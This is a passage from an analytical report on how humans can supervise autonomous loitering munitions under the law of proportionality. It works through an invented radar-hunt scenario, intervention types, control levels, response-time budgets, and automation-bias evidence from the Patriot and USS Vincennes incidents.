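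Crootof is more optimistic in a 2015 post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, arguing that armed forces already use autonomous weapons in compliance with the proportionality rule. Even so, she advises that commanders should generally not authorise them for long-range unsupervised missions or in unknown territory. The munition in the radar hunt has a much smaller task, but an hour without supervision would raise the same concern if the area were unfamiliar. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, also stresses how much judgement the rule requires, and uses it to explore how the law should change to govern these weapons.

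### Setting a ceiling on civilian harm in advance

Roorda argued that machines do not have to calculate proportionality if people have judged it beforehand. Zając works out how people could do this by setting a ceiling on civilian harm in advance, like the threshold Schmitt and Thurnher described, and using software to estimate the harm of each strike during the attack. The staff would set an individual ceiling for a particular bridge or headquarters. They would set what Zając calls a "price tag" for a class of targets, such as tanks in one sector of the front, and revise it every few days.

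Zając thinks software can estimate the harm at least as well as human analysts, because the task is mostly physics. Armed forces already use programs that predict the effects of explosions. A pilot may also be tempted to underestimate the harm so that a strike can go ahead, a motive that software lacks. For indirect harm, the staff could load a database of power plants, water works and hospitals, whose locations rarely change.

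A program that models blast perfectly will still produce the wrong estimate of civilian harm if it has no information about a bus carrying 20 people that has just stopped beside the radar. Its accuracy in predicting explosions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it can predict civilian harm accurately.

A preset ceiling on civilian deaths accounts for changes in expected harm, but it leaves the military advantage fixed at whatever the commander believed beforehand. In the radar hunt, suppose the commander sets the ceiling at three civilian deaths per radar because of the danger to the raid. When the bus stops, the software estimates 12 deaths and the munition holds fire, provided its sensors have detected the passengers. When headquarters calls off the raid, the estimate for the two farm workers is still two, so the munition strikes, even though the commander would by now have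 lowered the ceiling to one or zero. The same thing happens if the battery is already disabled.

Zając would deal with this partly by having each proportionality judgement expire after a set time. He writes that a railway line important to the enemy's supplies will probably be just as important a day later, whereas a building may stop being central to the enemy's defences within an hour. Setting a time limit helps when military advantage fades at a predictable rate, but less with a raid that headquarters may cancel at any minute.

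A price tag works better when the raid is cancelled. Zając bases it only on the minimum value of destroying a type of equipment, which is that the enemy has one fewer, and treats any extra value in the particular situation as zero. If the commander had set the ceiling for radars this way, cancelling the raid would not have made it too high.

But the minimum value may be hard to set, because the ICRC holds that the advantage of destroying identical objects varies with the wider military situation. A commander could respond by setting a very low limit on civilian harm. But a limit low enough to be safe in nearly every situation would allow hardly any civilian harm, which comes close to the ICRC's demand that armed forces use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians.

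Even a cautious limit on civilian harm can be too high if the battery is already disabled. Zając concedes that a weapon may fail to recognise that equipment is broken or abandoned, and that striking it needlessly cannot justify harm to civilians. Such a strike may still bring a small benefit, he notes, by preventing the enemy from recovering the equipment. He wants commanders to allow for how likely this mistake is. If they believe that one radar in five is useless, for instance, they could lower the limit for all five. That is reasonable as long as nobody knows which radar is useless. Once an officer finds out, the average value of the five can no longer justify killing a farm worker beside that radar.

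Zając compares a weapon that cannot receive new instructions in time to a pilot or a submarine crew who are out of contact and act on obsolete orders. The comparison is fair for deciding whom to blame, but it leaves out what the pilot might notice without any message, such as smoke from launchers that have already been wrecked.

Some researchers would go further than Zając and let the weapon assess military advantage too. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes software that would simulate many scenarios, work out how much weight to give proportionality and "force protection", and then decide whether to fire. Force protection is the paper's approximation of military advantage. The paper's invented test case assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for both. It therefore leaves out the problem in the radar hunt, where the munition's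 score for advantage becomes wrong as soon as headquarters cancels the raid.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) reports a simulation in which a person and an AI assistant spend an hour planning how to suppress an air-defence network without firing at it. The operation might cut off civilians' fibre-optic connections. The simulated team finds a lawful balance at first, but under high uncertainty the modelled advantage drops below zero, while a cap keeps civilian harm from exceeding a set level but does not reduce it. The result is weak evidence about real military staffs because the equations make advantage depend partly on how much authority the team has. It still illustrates why capping the harm cannot keep an operation proportionate if its advantage disappears.

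### Numerical casualty cut-offs

Armed forces have planned ordinary strikes using a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior commander must approve the strike. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) presents these values as one example of a wider trend towards turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numbers. She warns that the speed and scale of AI tools for planning attacks could strengthen this trend, until commanders treat proportionality as a computation and exercise less judgement. She accepts that the same tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

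Dorsey writes about software that advises people, but her concern applies even more strongly to a weapon that selects its own targets. When a staff must consult a superior about strikes expected to kill more than five civilians, a commander still has to decide whether a target justifies a strike that will probably kill two. Nobody makes that decision if the staff load the same number into a munition as its ceiling. The munition can then attack anything that matches the target profile, even if the attack will probably kill as many as five civilians.

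This is a reason to use ceilings only to stop strikes. The munition should hold fire if the estimated harm is above the ceiling, but an estimate below it should not be enough to justify the strike, because somebody still has to keep track of what the strike would achieve.

### What a supervisor would need to know

A remote supervisor who never hears about the raid may be no better than the machine at tracking changes in military advantage. Zając quotes with approval the view that junior soldiers, who do not know a target's value in the wider plan, should not halt an attack on their own initiative unless the civilian harm would be extreme. By that standard, a supervisor who did not know about the raid might stop the strike because of the bus, but would have no grounds to stop it after headquarters cancelled the raid.

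The objection is correct for a supervisor who has only the munition's data. To judge proportionality better than the munition's software, the supervisor in the radar hunt would need:

- live video of everything within reach of the warhead's effects and of the roads leading there, with a count of the people in view;
- an estimate of the harm that this warhead would cause at this distance, and how uncertain it is;
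- the commander's reason for attacking the radars, and how much civilian harm the commander accepted for that reason;
- the current status and timing of the raid;
- damage reports on the batteries, and a list of the radars that still threaten the route;
- the civilian harm that earlier strikes in the same operation have caused;
- the time and source of each piece of information.

The munition cannot supply most of this information. Headquarters has to send it without waiting for a request, because a supervisor has no reason to ask about a raid that was on schedule ten minutes ago.

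The commander can make the supervisor's task easier by attaching conditions to the attack, such as an order to suspend all strikes if headquarters cancels the raid. The supervisor then needs prompt notice of the cancellation but does not have to judge what the raid was worth. For changes the commander did not foresee, the supervisor needs a way to reach an officer who knows the plan, and permission to suspend the attack while waiting for an answer. Zając suggests that if the link can carry only small amounts of data, the weapon could send its harm estimate to a commander, who would make the judgement and reply. This would work well if the estimate included the bus and the commander knew about the raid.

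Headquarters could also send the cancellation straight to the munition, which would be quicker than going through a supervisor. But suppose the bus has stopped 150 metres from the radar, where the danger to its passengers is small but uncertain, and headquarters has postponed the raid until the afternoon instead of cancelling it. The estimated harm is still below the ceiling and the raid has not been cancelled, so neither condition would stop the attack. Someone who knows about both the bus and the delay can see that there is no need to put 20 people at risk this morning.

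## What a supervisor can do during an attack, and in how much time

A supervisor who knows about both the bus and the postponed raid can protect people only if there is still a way to change what the munition does. That depends on which commands the designers have provided and how quickly each one takes effect. The supervisor monitors and commands the weapon through an interface of screens, buttons and software. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) describes this interface as the means of intervening when other controls fail or when events on the ground prove the planning assumptions wrong.

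### The available interventions

According to Boulanin and colleagues, a supervisor on the loop can veto or override the weapon's choice of target, abort its task, deactivate it or take control of it remotely. If the weapon accepts new settings during the attack, the supervisor can also tighten the limits that the commander set at activation. In the radar hunt, the commands might work like this:

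| Intervention | Effect on the munition | A deviation it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Veto one strike | It leaves one target alone and keeps searching | A crew surrenders beside its radar |
| Suspend all strikes | It keeps flying but attacks nothing until somebody releases it | Headquarters postpones the raid |
| Shrink the area or time | It stops searching part of the box, or finishes early | Refugees enter the northern fields |
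| Shorten the target list | It ignores a particular transmitter or type of signal | Staff learn that a civilian airfield has a matching transmitter |
| Redirect | It attacks a different target or aim point | The chosen radar has moved beside a clinic, but another stands alone in a field |
| Take manual control | A person steers it and decides what it strikes | Its software misreads what its camera shows |
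| Deactivate or destroy | It can no longer strike anything | A navigation fault carries it towards the edge of the box |

A supervisor's veto has to stay in force after the munition drops its target. If a radar crew surrenders but the radar keeps transmitting, for example, the munition could find the same signal a minute later and attack it. The veto therefore needs to specify an area and a duration, such as no strikes within 100 metres of the radar for the rest of the hour.

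Suspension is appropriate when the supervisor has doubts about the whole attack, but somebody then has to decide whether and when to resume. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal for rules on when an autonomous weapon may fire, includes an override that cancels any pending or unfinished action. The weapon must then wait for a new "key", a coded instruction, before it acts again. That rule would suit the postponed raid, because a munition that resumed by itself after ten minutes would be acting on the commander's assessment from 10:00, when the raid was still due at 11:00.

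Manual control demands the most from the communication link. Boulanin and colleagues say it needs physical controls such as a joystick, a view of the target and its surroundings, and a link that can carry raw sensor data.

Deactivating a weapon prevents further strikes, but a munition already in flight still has to come down. Destroying it above a village could scatter fragments over the people the supervisor wants to protect. A gun on a ship doesn't pose this problem. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that people could physically disable close-in weapons that stopped responding to commands. A separate way to stop the weapon is valuable because the fault that makes it dangerous may also block the stop command.

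Armed forces already have weapons that accept some of these commands. Boulanin and colleagues report that a vehicle's crew can switch off its active protection system if the surroundings make it unsafe to use. They also say that manufacturers intend most loitering munitions to be used under supervision. Some munitions have onboard sensors and a link through which the user can monitor the attack and intervene, while others depend on separate surveillance of the weapon and its surroundings. Roorda gives the example of a cruise missile that operators can reprogramme in flight, which lets them choose a new target as well as stop the attack. These examples show what the weapons allow, but not how often supervisors have called off a strike or whether their commands arrived in time.

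### Stopping one strike and choosing another

Vetoing a strike, suspending the attack or shrinking the permitted area only removes strikes that the commander has already assessed. Redirecting the munition adds a strike that the assessment may not have covered, so someone must check distinction and proportionality again for the new target. Enlarging the area, extending the time limit or adding a signal to the target list also requires a new assessment. In NATO's dynamic targeting, someone with authority must approve an attack on a newly found target, and a supervisor who is allowed to stop strikes does not necessarily have that authority.

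At Grdelica, the controller aimed the second bomb at a different point on the same bridge. The case shows that even a small change of aim can require another look at the target.

A supervisor should be able to stop a munition on suspicion but redirect it only after verifying the new target. Wrongly stopping it usually leaves a radar intact, whereas wrongly redirecting it can kill people who were never in danger from the original plan. This reasoning is weaker for a ship's gun, because wrongly stopping it may let a missile hit the crew.

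In the last seconds of a dive, a supervisor might steer the munition into an empty field. That looks more like a precaution than a new attack, since the supervisor is trying to avoid harm, not to destroy anything in the field. The field still has to be empty, and the supervisor may not have time to check.

Stopping one strike can also weaken the case for the others. If the raid needs all four radars out of action, sparing one greatly reduces the advantage of destroying the other three. A supervisor who stops one strike may therefore need to suspend the rest until an officer who knows the plan has reconsidered them.

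### Five levels of human control

Some supervisors have much more control than others. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe five levels of control, which they adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, changing mainly levels 4 and 5.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
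| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | Selects the target | Must approve the attack before it starts | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override a choice or abort | On the loop |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets according to the goals set at planning or activation | Nothing further | Out of the loop |

Boulanin and colleagues warn that if the person at level 2 or 3 approves the machine's calculation without scrutinizing it, the system may be an autonomous weapon that only appears to be remote-controlled.

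The level can also change with the mode in use. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a Samsung sentry gun that uses motion detectors to find targets autonomously but does not fire by itself. Boulanin and colleagues say that such guns pass control to a human command centre once they have detected a target, which corresponds to level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2019 that a South Korean sentry gun could reportedly work at level 5 as well, although nobody seemed to have activated that mode. An inspector therefore could not tell from looking at the gun how much control its operators exercise.

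### Rules for choosing a level

Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to match the level of control to the circumstances through "if-then" rules. The "if" part of each rule describes three kinds of property:

- **What** the weapon is for: attack or defence, deliberate or dynamic targeting, and whether people are the target or are inside it.
- **Where** it operates: how quickly the surroundings change, and whether civilians, friendly forces or an enemy's autonomous systems are present.
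- **How** it works: whether it loiters, makes decisions by machine learning or operates in a swarm, since each of these can make it harder to predict.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives an example of an if-then rule whose "then" part sets the required level of human control. If a weapon serves only to defend against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then it requires level 4 control, which means a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it.

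Levels 1 and 2 apply unless states have agreed on an exception. Besides the exceptions for deliberate targeting and defensive weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider level 3 for attacks on people or crewed targets on the high seas or in deserts where there are no civilians. They stop at level 3 because a person must still be able to check whether anyone there has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

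Under these rules, a person would have to choose each radar in the hunt, not just hold a veto, so the munition would no longer operate autonomously. The munition is used offensively, searches for targets that nobody has individually identified, may strike a vehicle with a crew inside, and flies over farmland with a village in one corner. It also loiters, which Amoroso and Tamburrini treat as a reason for more human control, and none of their exceptions applies.

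Their rules are harder to apply when the properties favour different levels. An empty desert would allow level 3 for the radar hunt, but the loitering would still favour level 1 or 2. States would have to decide which matters more. An active protection system in a crowded street poses a similar problem, because its purpose fits the example rule but the street is not a structured setting. Requiring a person to choose each target would make the system useless, since the incoming rocket would arrive before the person could choose. Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss an exception for defensive weapons without mentioning place, so it is unclear whether they would allow the system in the street.

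Even the boundary of level 5 is unclear in some cases. Suppose a person identifies a line of tanks and fires several missiles, which coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile selects its own target, but Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1 because the person has already defined the targets so precisely. They would not do the same for a British Brimstone missile that searches a "kill box" for any tanks there, though they call this a borderline case.

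The Brimstone's users also seem to have had doubts. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an earlier version worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person select the target by laser. This increased human control but did not provide a way to call the missile back.

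### How referral works

Referral combines levels: level 4 or 5 applies within the weapon's limits, and level 3 outside them. Suppose the munition has a camera and software that looks for people and vehicles near a radar, and the commander allows no strike if any are within 200 metres. When a bus stops 150 metres away, referral works as follows:

1. The software detects that the bus is inside the limit.
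2. The munition holds fire and keeps circling.
3. It sends the supervisor the video, the position of the radar, the limit in question and its remaining flight time.
4. It waits for an answer until a set deadline.
5. If no permission has arrived by then, it leaves the target alone.

The last step protects the passengers if the link fails or the supervisor is busy. Designers can also choose the opposite default. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that lets precise targeting continue after communication is lost.

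*Humanitarian Algorithms* proposes an early form of referral. The weapon carries out attacks that its programming expressly allows and refrains from those that the laws of war or its rules of engagement forbid. If an attack is merely "not forbidden", the weapon refers it to a human operator, who may carry it out. With this middle category, designers do not have to classify every uncertain case as permitted or prohibited before the attack.

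Permission to proceed carries the same legal weight as any other approval of a strike. The supervisor must verify the radar and consider the harm to the people on the bus, not just confirm that the software measured 150 metres correctly. The video sent with the referral may show the bus but be too narrow to include the families walking towards it.

### What referral misses

A munition can refer a problem to its supervisor only if its software recognises the problem. A cancelled raid, a decoy on a roof or families hidden from the camera by trees might breach none of its limits, and the strike would then go ahead without any referral.

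The supervisor therefore needs a veto as well as independent information, because being able to respond to the weapon's prompts does not help when it issues none.

The earlier calculation assumed that supervision would deal with four out of five deviations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the munition's software recognises four in every ten deviations and refers them to the supervisor, who answers them all correctly. To reach eight in ten, the supervisor must also notice and stop four of the remaining six without a prompt. Referral leaves fewer deviations for the supervisor to notice unprompted, but they are the ones that are hardest for software to recognise.

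More sensitive limits would catch more deviations but also produce more referrals for the supervisor. If every farm truck within 200 metres of a radar triggers a referral, the munition might send 40 in an hour. At 30 seconds each, they would occupy the supervisor for 20 minutes. During that time, the munition could attack another radar that did not trigger a referral. The commander could prevent this by setting the munition to suspend all strikes while a referral is open, but it would then be unable to attack for a third of the hour.

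### A time budget for one command

Suppose the munition has just selected a radar as its target, and a bus has already stopped beside the radar. The supervisor has a live view of the area and can veto the strike. The times below are invented.

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the supervisor notices the bus | 10 | 10 |
| Assessment: the supervisor judges whether it makes the strike unlawful | 15 | 25 |
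| Decision: the supervisor chooses to veto the strike and gives the command | 5 | 30 |
| Transmission: the command reaches the munition | 2 | 32 |

If the munition starts its final dive immediately and hits the radar after 20 seconds, the veto arrives 12 seconds too late. If it first waits over the target for 40 seconds, it hits after 60 seconds, and the veto arrives 28 seconds before impact. The margin is a little smaller in practice because the munition needs time and height to pull out of the dive.

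A delay in any one step can use up that margin:

| Arrangement | Time needed | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate 20-second dive | 32 s | 20 s | 12 s too late |
| 40-second wait, then the dive | 32 s | 60 s | 28 s to spare |
| Same wait, but assessment takes 45 s | 62 s | 60 s | 2 s too late |
| Same wait, but transmission takes 2 minutes | 150 s | 60 s | 90 s too late |

The assumed two-minute delay is within the milliseconds-to-minutes range that Boulanin and colleagues give for the time between a user's decision and the weapon carrying it out. The time budget should also include any video delay. If the supervisor's video is five seconds behind, the veto takes 37 seconds from the moment the bus stops.

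Having the munition wait over the target gives the supervisor a chance to deal with a bus that is already there, but it helps less if the bus arrives later. If a bus pulls up halfway through a one-minute wait, a veto that takes 32 seconds comes two seconds too late. A two-minute wait would not solve this, because a bus could still arrive in the last 32 seconds. Only a faster response would shorten that period.

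One option is to let the supervisor suspend the strike before completing the assessment. If the supervisor presses a button two seconds after noticing the bus, and transmission takes another two, the command reaches the munition after 14 seconds, at least six seconds before impact even if the munition dived immediately. The supervisor can then assess the bus while the munition circles. Article 57(2)(b) supports this sequence, since it provides for suspending an attack as well as cancelling it. But this approach works only if the munition can pull out of its dive in the last six seconds and the supervisor has permission to act before being sure.

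Redirecting takes longer than stopping because the supervisor also has to find and assess another target, and may need a commander's approval. The munition therefore has to be able to delay its attack while people decide. Otherwise the supervisor would face pressure to choose a new target during the dive, when there is least time to verify it.

Waiting also gives the radar crew time to switch off their transmitter, drive away or shoot at the munition. The commander could reduce this risk by making the munition wait only when civilians might be near, but the munition would then have to recognise those situations before diving, so this option has the same weakness as referral.

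### What supervision needs from designers and commanders

A supervisor needs live information good enough to support a different conclusion from the weapon's. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite P.C. Hew's distinction between sensors that allow software to infer that an object exists and sensors that extend a person's own senses. In the radar hunt, a symbol for a detected radar is the first kind of information, and live video is the second. A supervisor who sees only the symbol relies on the same inference that led the munition to attack.

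The display must help the supervisor use this information in the time available. Amoroso and Tamburrini want weapons to present their data in terms people can understand and to give reasons for their proposed actions. They wrote in 2019 that deep neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, mostly could not do this. But Puscas warns that dashboards designed to show how an AI system works add complexity that can compromise human control. The supervisor in the radar hunt has only 15 seconds for assessment, too little to make much use of a long explanation of why the signal matched.

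A more useful display would show the bus, its distance from the radar, the likely reach of the blast and the seconds left for a stop command to work. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that interfaces show how accurate their information is, perhaps by colour, and let operators concentrate on their main task instead of steering the machine. Verdiesen's *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* bases oversight on elements that people can observe before and during deployment. This approach could let a supervisor who doesn't understand the munition's software check whether it stays inside the box and responds to a suspension command.

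Commanders also have to give the supervisor authority to stop the attack without asking first. A 30-second call to headquarters would nearly double the time needed for the veto. The supervisor should know in advance which cases require suspending the attack immediately, and who may allow it to resume. If supervisors expect punishment for every radar they wrongly spare, they may rarely use this authority.

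One person may not be enough. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robotic vehicles safely:

People = vehicles + payloads + 1

The additional person is a safety officer. One munition with a single payload would need three people, who might divide the work between watching the target, watching the surroundings and checking the weapon. Ten such munitions would need 21 people. The formula is a general guide, not a measure of how many people a particular attack needs, but it casts doubt on the assumption that one supervisor can watch a whole swarm. Dividing the work also creates a risk that each person expects somebody else to stop the strike.

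The stop function needs testing with the people who will use it. Boulanin and colleagues recommend trials before a weapon enters service to find out whether the planned form of control works in practice. For the radar hunt, the trials should use supervisors who do not know when a bus will appear, and should include one command sent during the final dive and another sent over a slow link. The slowest responses matter as well as the average, because a crew that usually takes 32 seconds but sometimes takes 62 cannot rely on the 40-second wait.

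Every attack should also leave a record. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for states to keep records of each engagement and, if there is enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation, give them to a treaty organisation on request. For supervision, the record should show what was on the screen, when the bus first became visible, when the supervisor gave the command and when the munition received it. Investigators could then tell whether the supervisor decided late or the link was slow, and trainers could replace the invented times in the budget with measurements from real crews.

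## How well people supervise automated weapons

The time budget for the radar hunt assumed a supervisor who notices a bus within ten seconds, judges the danger correctly and gives the right command. Air-defence crews have killed civilians and people on their own side even though they could stop or withhold a launch. Evidence about supervision comes from those accidents and from experiments, most of which used tasks far simpler than an attack.

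### How supervision fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors. These errors take two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For instance, the munition might recommend a strike to the supervisor, who approves it even though the video shows a bus. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. If the munition's software fails to recognise the bus, the supervisor may assume that the area is clear.

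Accurate automation can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the munition's software picks a wrong target once in 500 strikes. On average, a supervisor who watches ten strikes a week would wait almost a year to see a mistake, and by then would have good reason to trust the software.

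People can also reject sound advice from an algorithm, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. A supervisor with this tendency would stop strikes that should go ahead.

Attention is a separate problem. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that occasionally jumped two steps instead of one, and they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. The radar hunt lasts an hour, and the screen may show only fields for most of that time. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, note that military work often consists of long inactive periods followed by short bursts of urgent decisions. They use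 the Yerkes-Dodson curve, a century-old model in which performance is poor when people have too little to do, improves as they get busier, and falls again once they have too much.

A supervisor who has stopped following an attack needs time to catch up. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A supervisor who looks up when an alarm sounds may immediately see a bus near the target, but still has to work out whether the blast would reach it and whether it will have left before the warhead arrives.

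Too much information can be as harmful as too little. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and operators received hundreds of alarms in a very short time. Cummings and colleagues recount that the operators focused on several wrong explanations and ignored some readings that did not fit.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March one hit a British Tornado in friendly airspace, killing both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission, killing the pilot. In between, on 25 March, the pilot of an American F-16 fired a missile in self-defence at a Patriot battery after receiving a warning that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft.

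In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve an engagement, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto it. Cummings and colleagues write that crews typically left the system in automatic mode and had about 15 seconds to use the veto. Radars of neighbouring batteries could also create false targets on an operator's screen. Fifteen seconds was not enough time to both sort out false targets and contact someone who might know whether an aircraft was friendly.

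In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the inquiry considered the criteria for that class too broad. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but they got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They also had limited information about the surrounding airspace, because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered generic threats but had not concentrated on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

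This account does not fit easily with a 15-second veto. A crew with a minute to decide whether to engage seems to have been approving a launch rather than failing to stop one. If so, the Tornado case is evidence against the assumption that requiring human approval is enough to prevent a wrongful strike. There was a person in the loop, but that person had little information other than the machine's classification.

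Responsibility was widely shared. The machine misclassified the aircraft, the identification equipment on one or both sides did not work as intended, and commanders had deployed a battery before its communications arrived. Training was also weak across the force. According to Cummings and colleagues, the US Army acknowledged afterwards that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for the automatic mode were unclear, and that operators often lost track of aircraft. It described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) also describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made worse by the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

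Automation bias explains only part of what happened to the Tornado, though writers on the subject often cite these shootdowns. A biased operator ignores evidence that the machine is wrong, but the missile crew had hardly any such evidence, and the unanswered query seemed to confirm the computer's classification. A working data link would have helped more than greater vigilance.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

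On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system could attack automatically, but in this case the captain decided to fire, with the help of automated aids. The case is therefore evidence about how people use a machine's information under pressure, and only indirectly about how they supervise autonomous attacks.

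Later writers draw nearly opposite lessons from the Aegis crew's attack on a civilian airliner. CNAS blames the cognitive overload of commanders facing several threats at once, and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented the attack. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result.

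The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports parts of both accounts. Recordings showed that Aegis had tracked the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, which suggested an airliner but did not identify one. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. An operator also reported a military code, probably from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas.

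The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the fight with the gunboats. The crew called the aircraft by radio and received no answer. They could have checked its altitude again, but the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Somebody had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

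The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data, and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw as one. The fault therefore lay mostly in how people read and reported the data, though the display made the mistake easier to make and harder to catch. Command decisions also contributed, since the ship was fighting a surface battle close to a commercial air route.

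Training people to distrust machines would have been the wrong remedy for the Vincennes incident. Human judgement is also a flawed standard for assessing automation. According to an analysis of operations in Afghanistan cited by CNAS, mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those mistakes.

### How many missiles one person can supervise

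Cummings and Guerlain tested operator overload in an experiment that Cummings and colleagues summarise. Forty-two US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew themselves. The operators watched the missiles' progress on a map and redirected them in flight when urgent targets appeared, while also doing secondary tasks. Urgent targets appeared every four minutes at the slower pace and every two at the faster.

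Operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12 on three measures of performance and on awareness of the situation. The result was the same at both paces. Performance in the experiment fell off once operators were busy about 70% of the time. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle more than about 16 aircraft.

In the radar hunt, 40 referrals an hour at 30 seconds each would occupy the supervisor for 20 minutes. Two such munitions would keep one person busy for 67% of the hour, just under the 70% threshold. A third would take up the entire hour, leaving no time to look for the bus that the software had missed.

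The experiment is better evidence that supervisors have a limit, even with automated flight, than of where that limit lies in a real attack. The operators were assigning missiles to targets and did not have to notice that a building had become a shelter or that families had stopped beside a radar. Watching the surroundings of 12 targets on live video would be a much larger task, so 12 is not a safe number for every weapon.

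*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) shows one reason why simple estimates of capacity, the number of drones one operator can handle, are too high. A basic model calculates capacity from how long a drone can fly unattended and how long each intervention takes. It leaves out the time a drone spends waiting because its operator has not noticed that it needs attention or has lost track of what it is doing. Including these waiting times reduced capacity by up to 67%. Even when the drones acted unless the operator objected, lost awareness alone reduced it by 36%, which would lower an estimate of 11 drones to 7.

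### Advice about enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States. After five practice rounds, respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

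In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. People also switched more often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

The main measure was whether people switched their answers, which is the right choice when good advice corrects a wrong answer. Many respondents also had little reason to prefer their own judgement, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising with no time limit, barely better than guessing. The curve shows who is open to a machine's advice, but it does not show that people with a little knowledge of AI would let more wrongful strikes through.

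Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time the researchers separated good advice from bad, using the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
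|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging a supervisor because it excludes the rounds in which the advice was correct. The cadets followed the machine's wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

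The figures for rejecting correct advice look less reliable. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, 1,180 in all, and AI gave advice in about 44% of them, or some 520. The 516 rounds in the table must therefore include nearly every round with advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet's first answer. About half of that advice would have been correct, so 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets turned down good advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, most had already given the right answer and kept it, since they had got 77% of their practice rounds right. The true rate of algorithm aversion is probably much lower than 44% (229 of 516).

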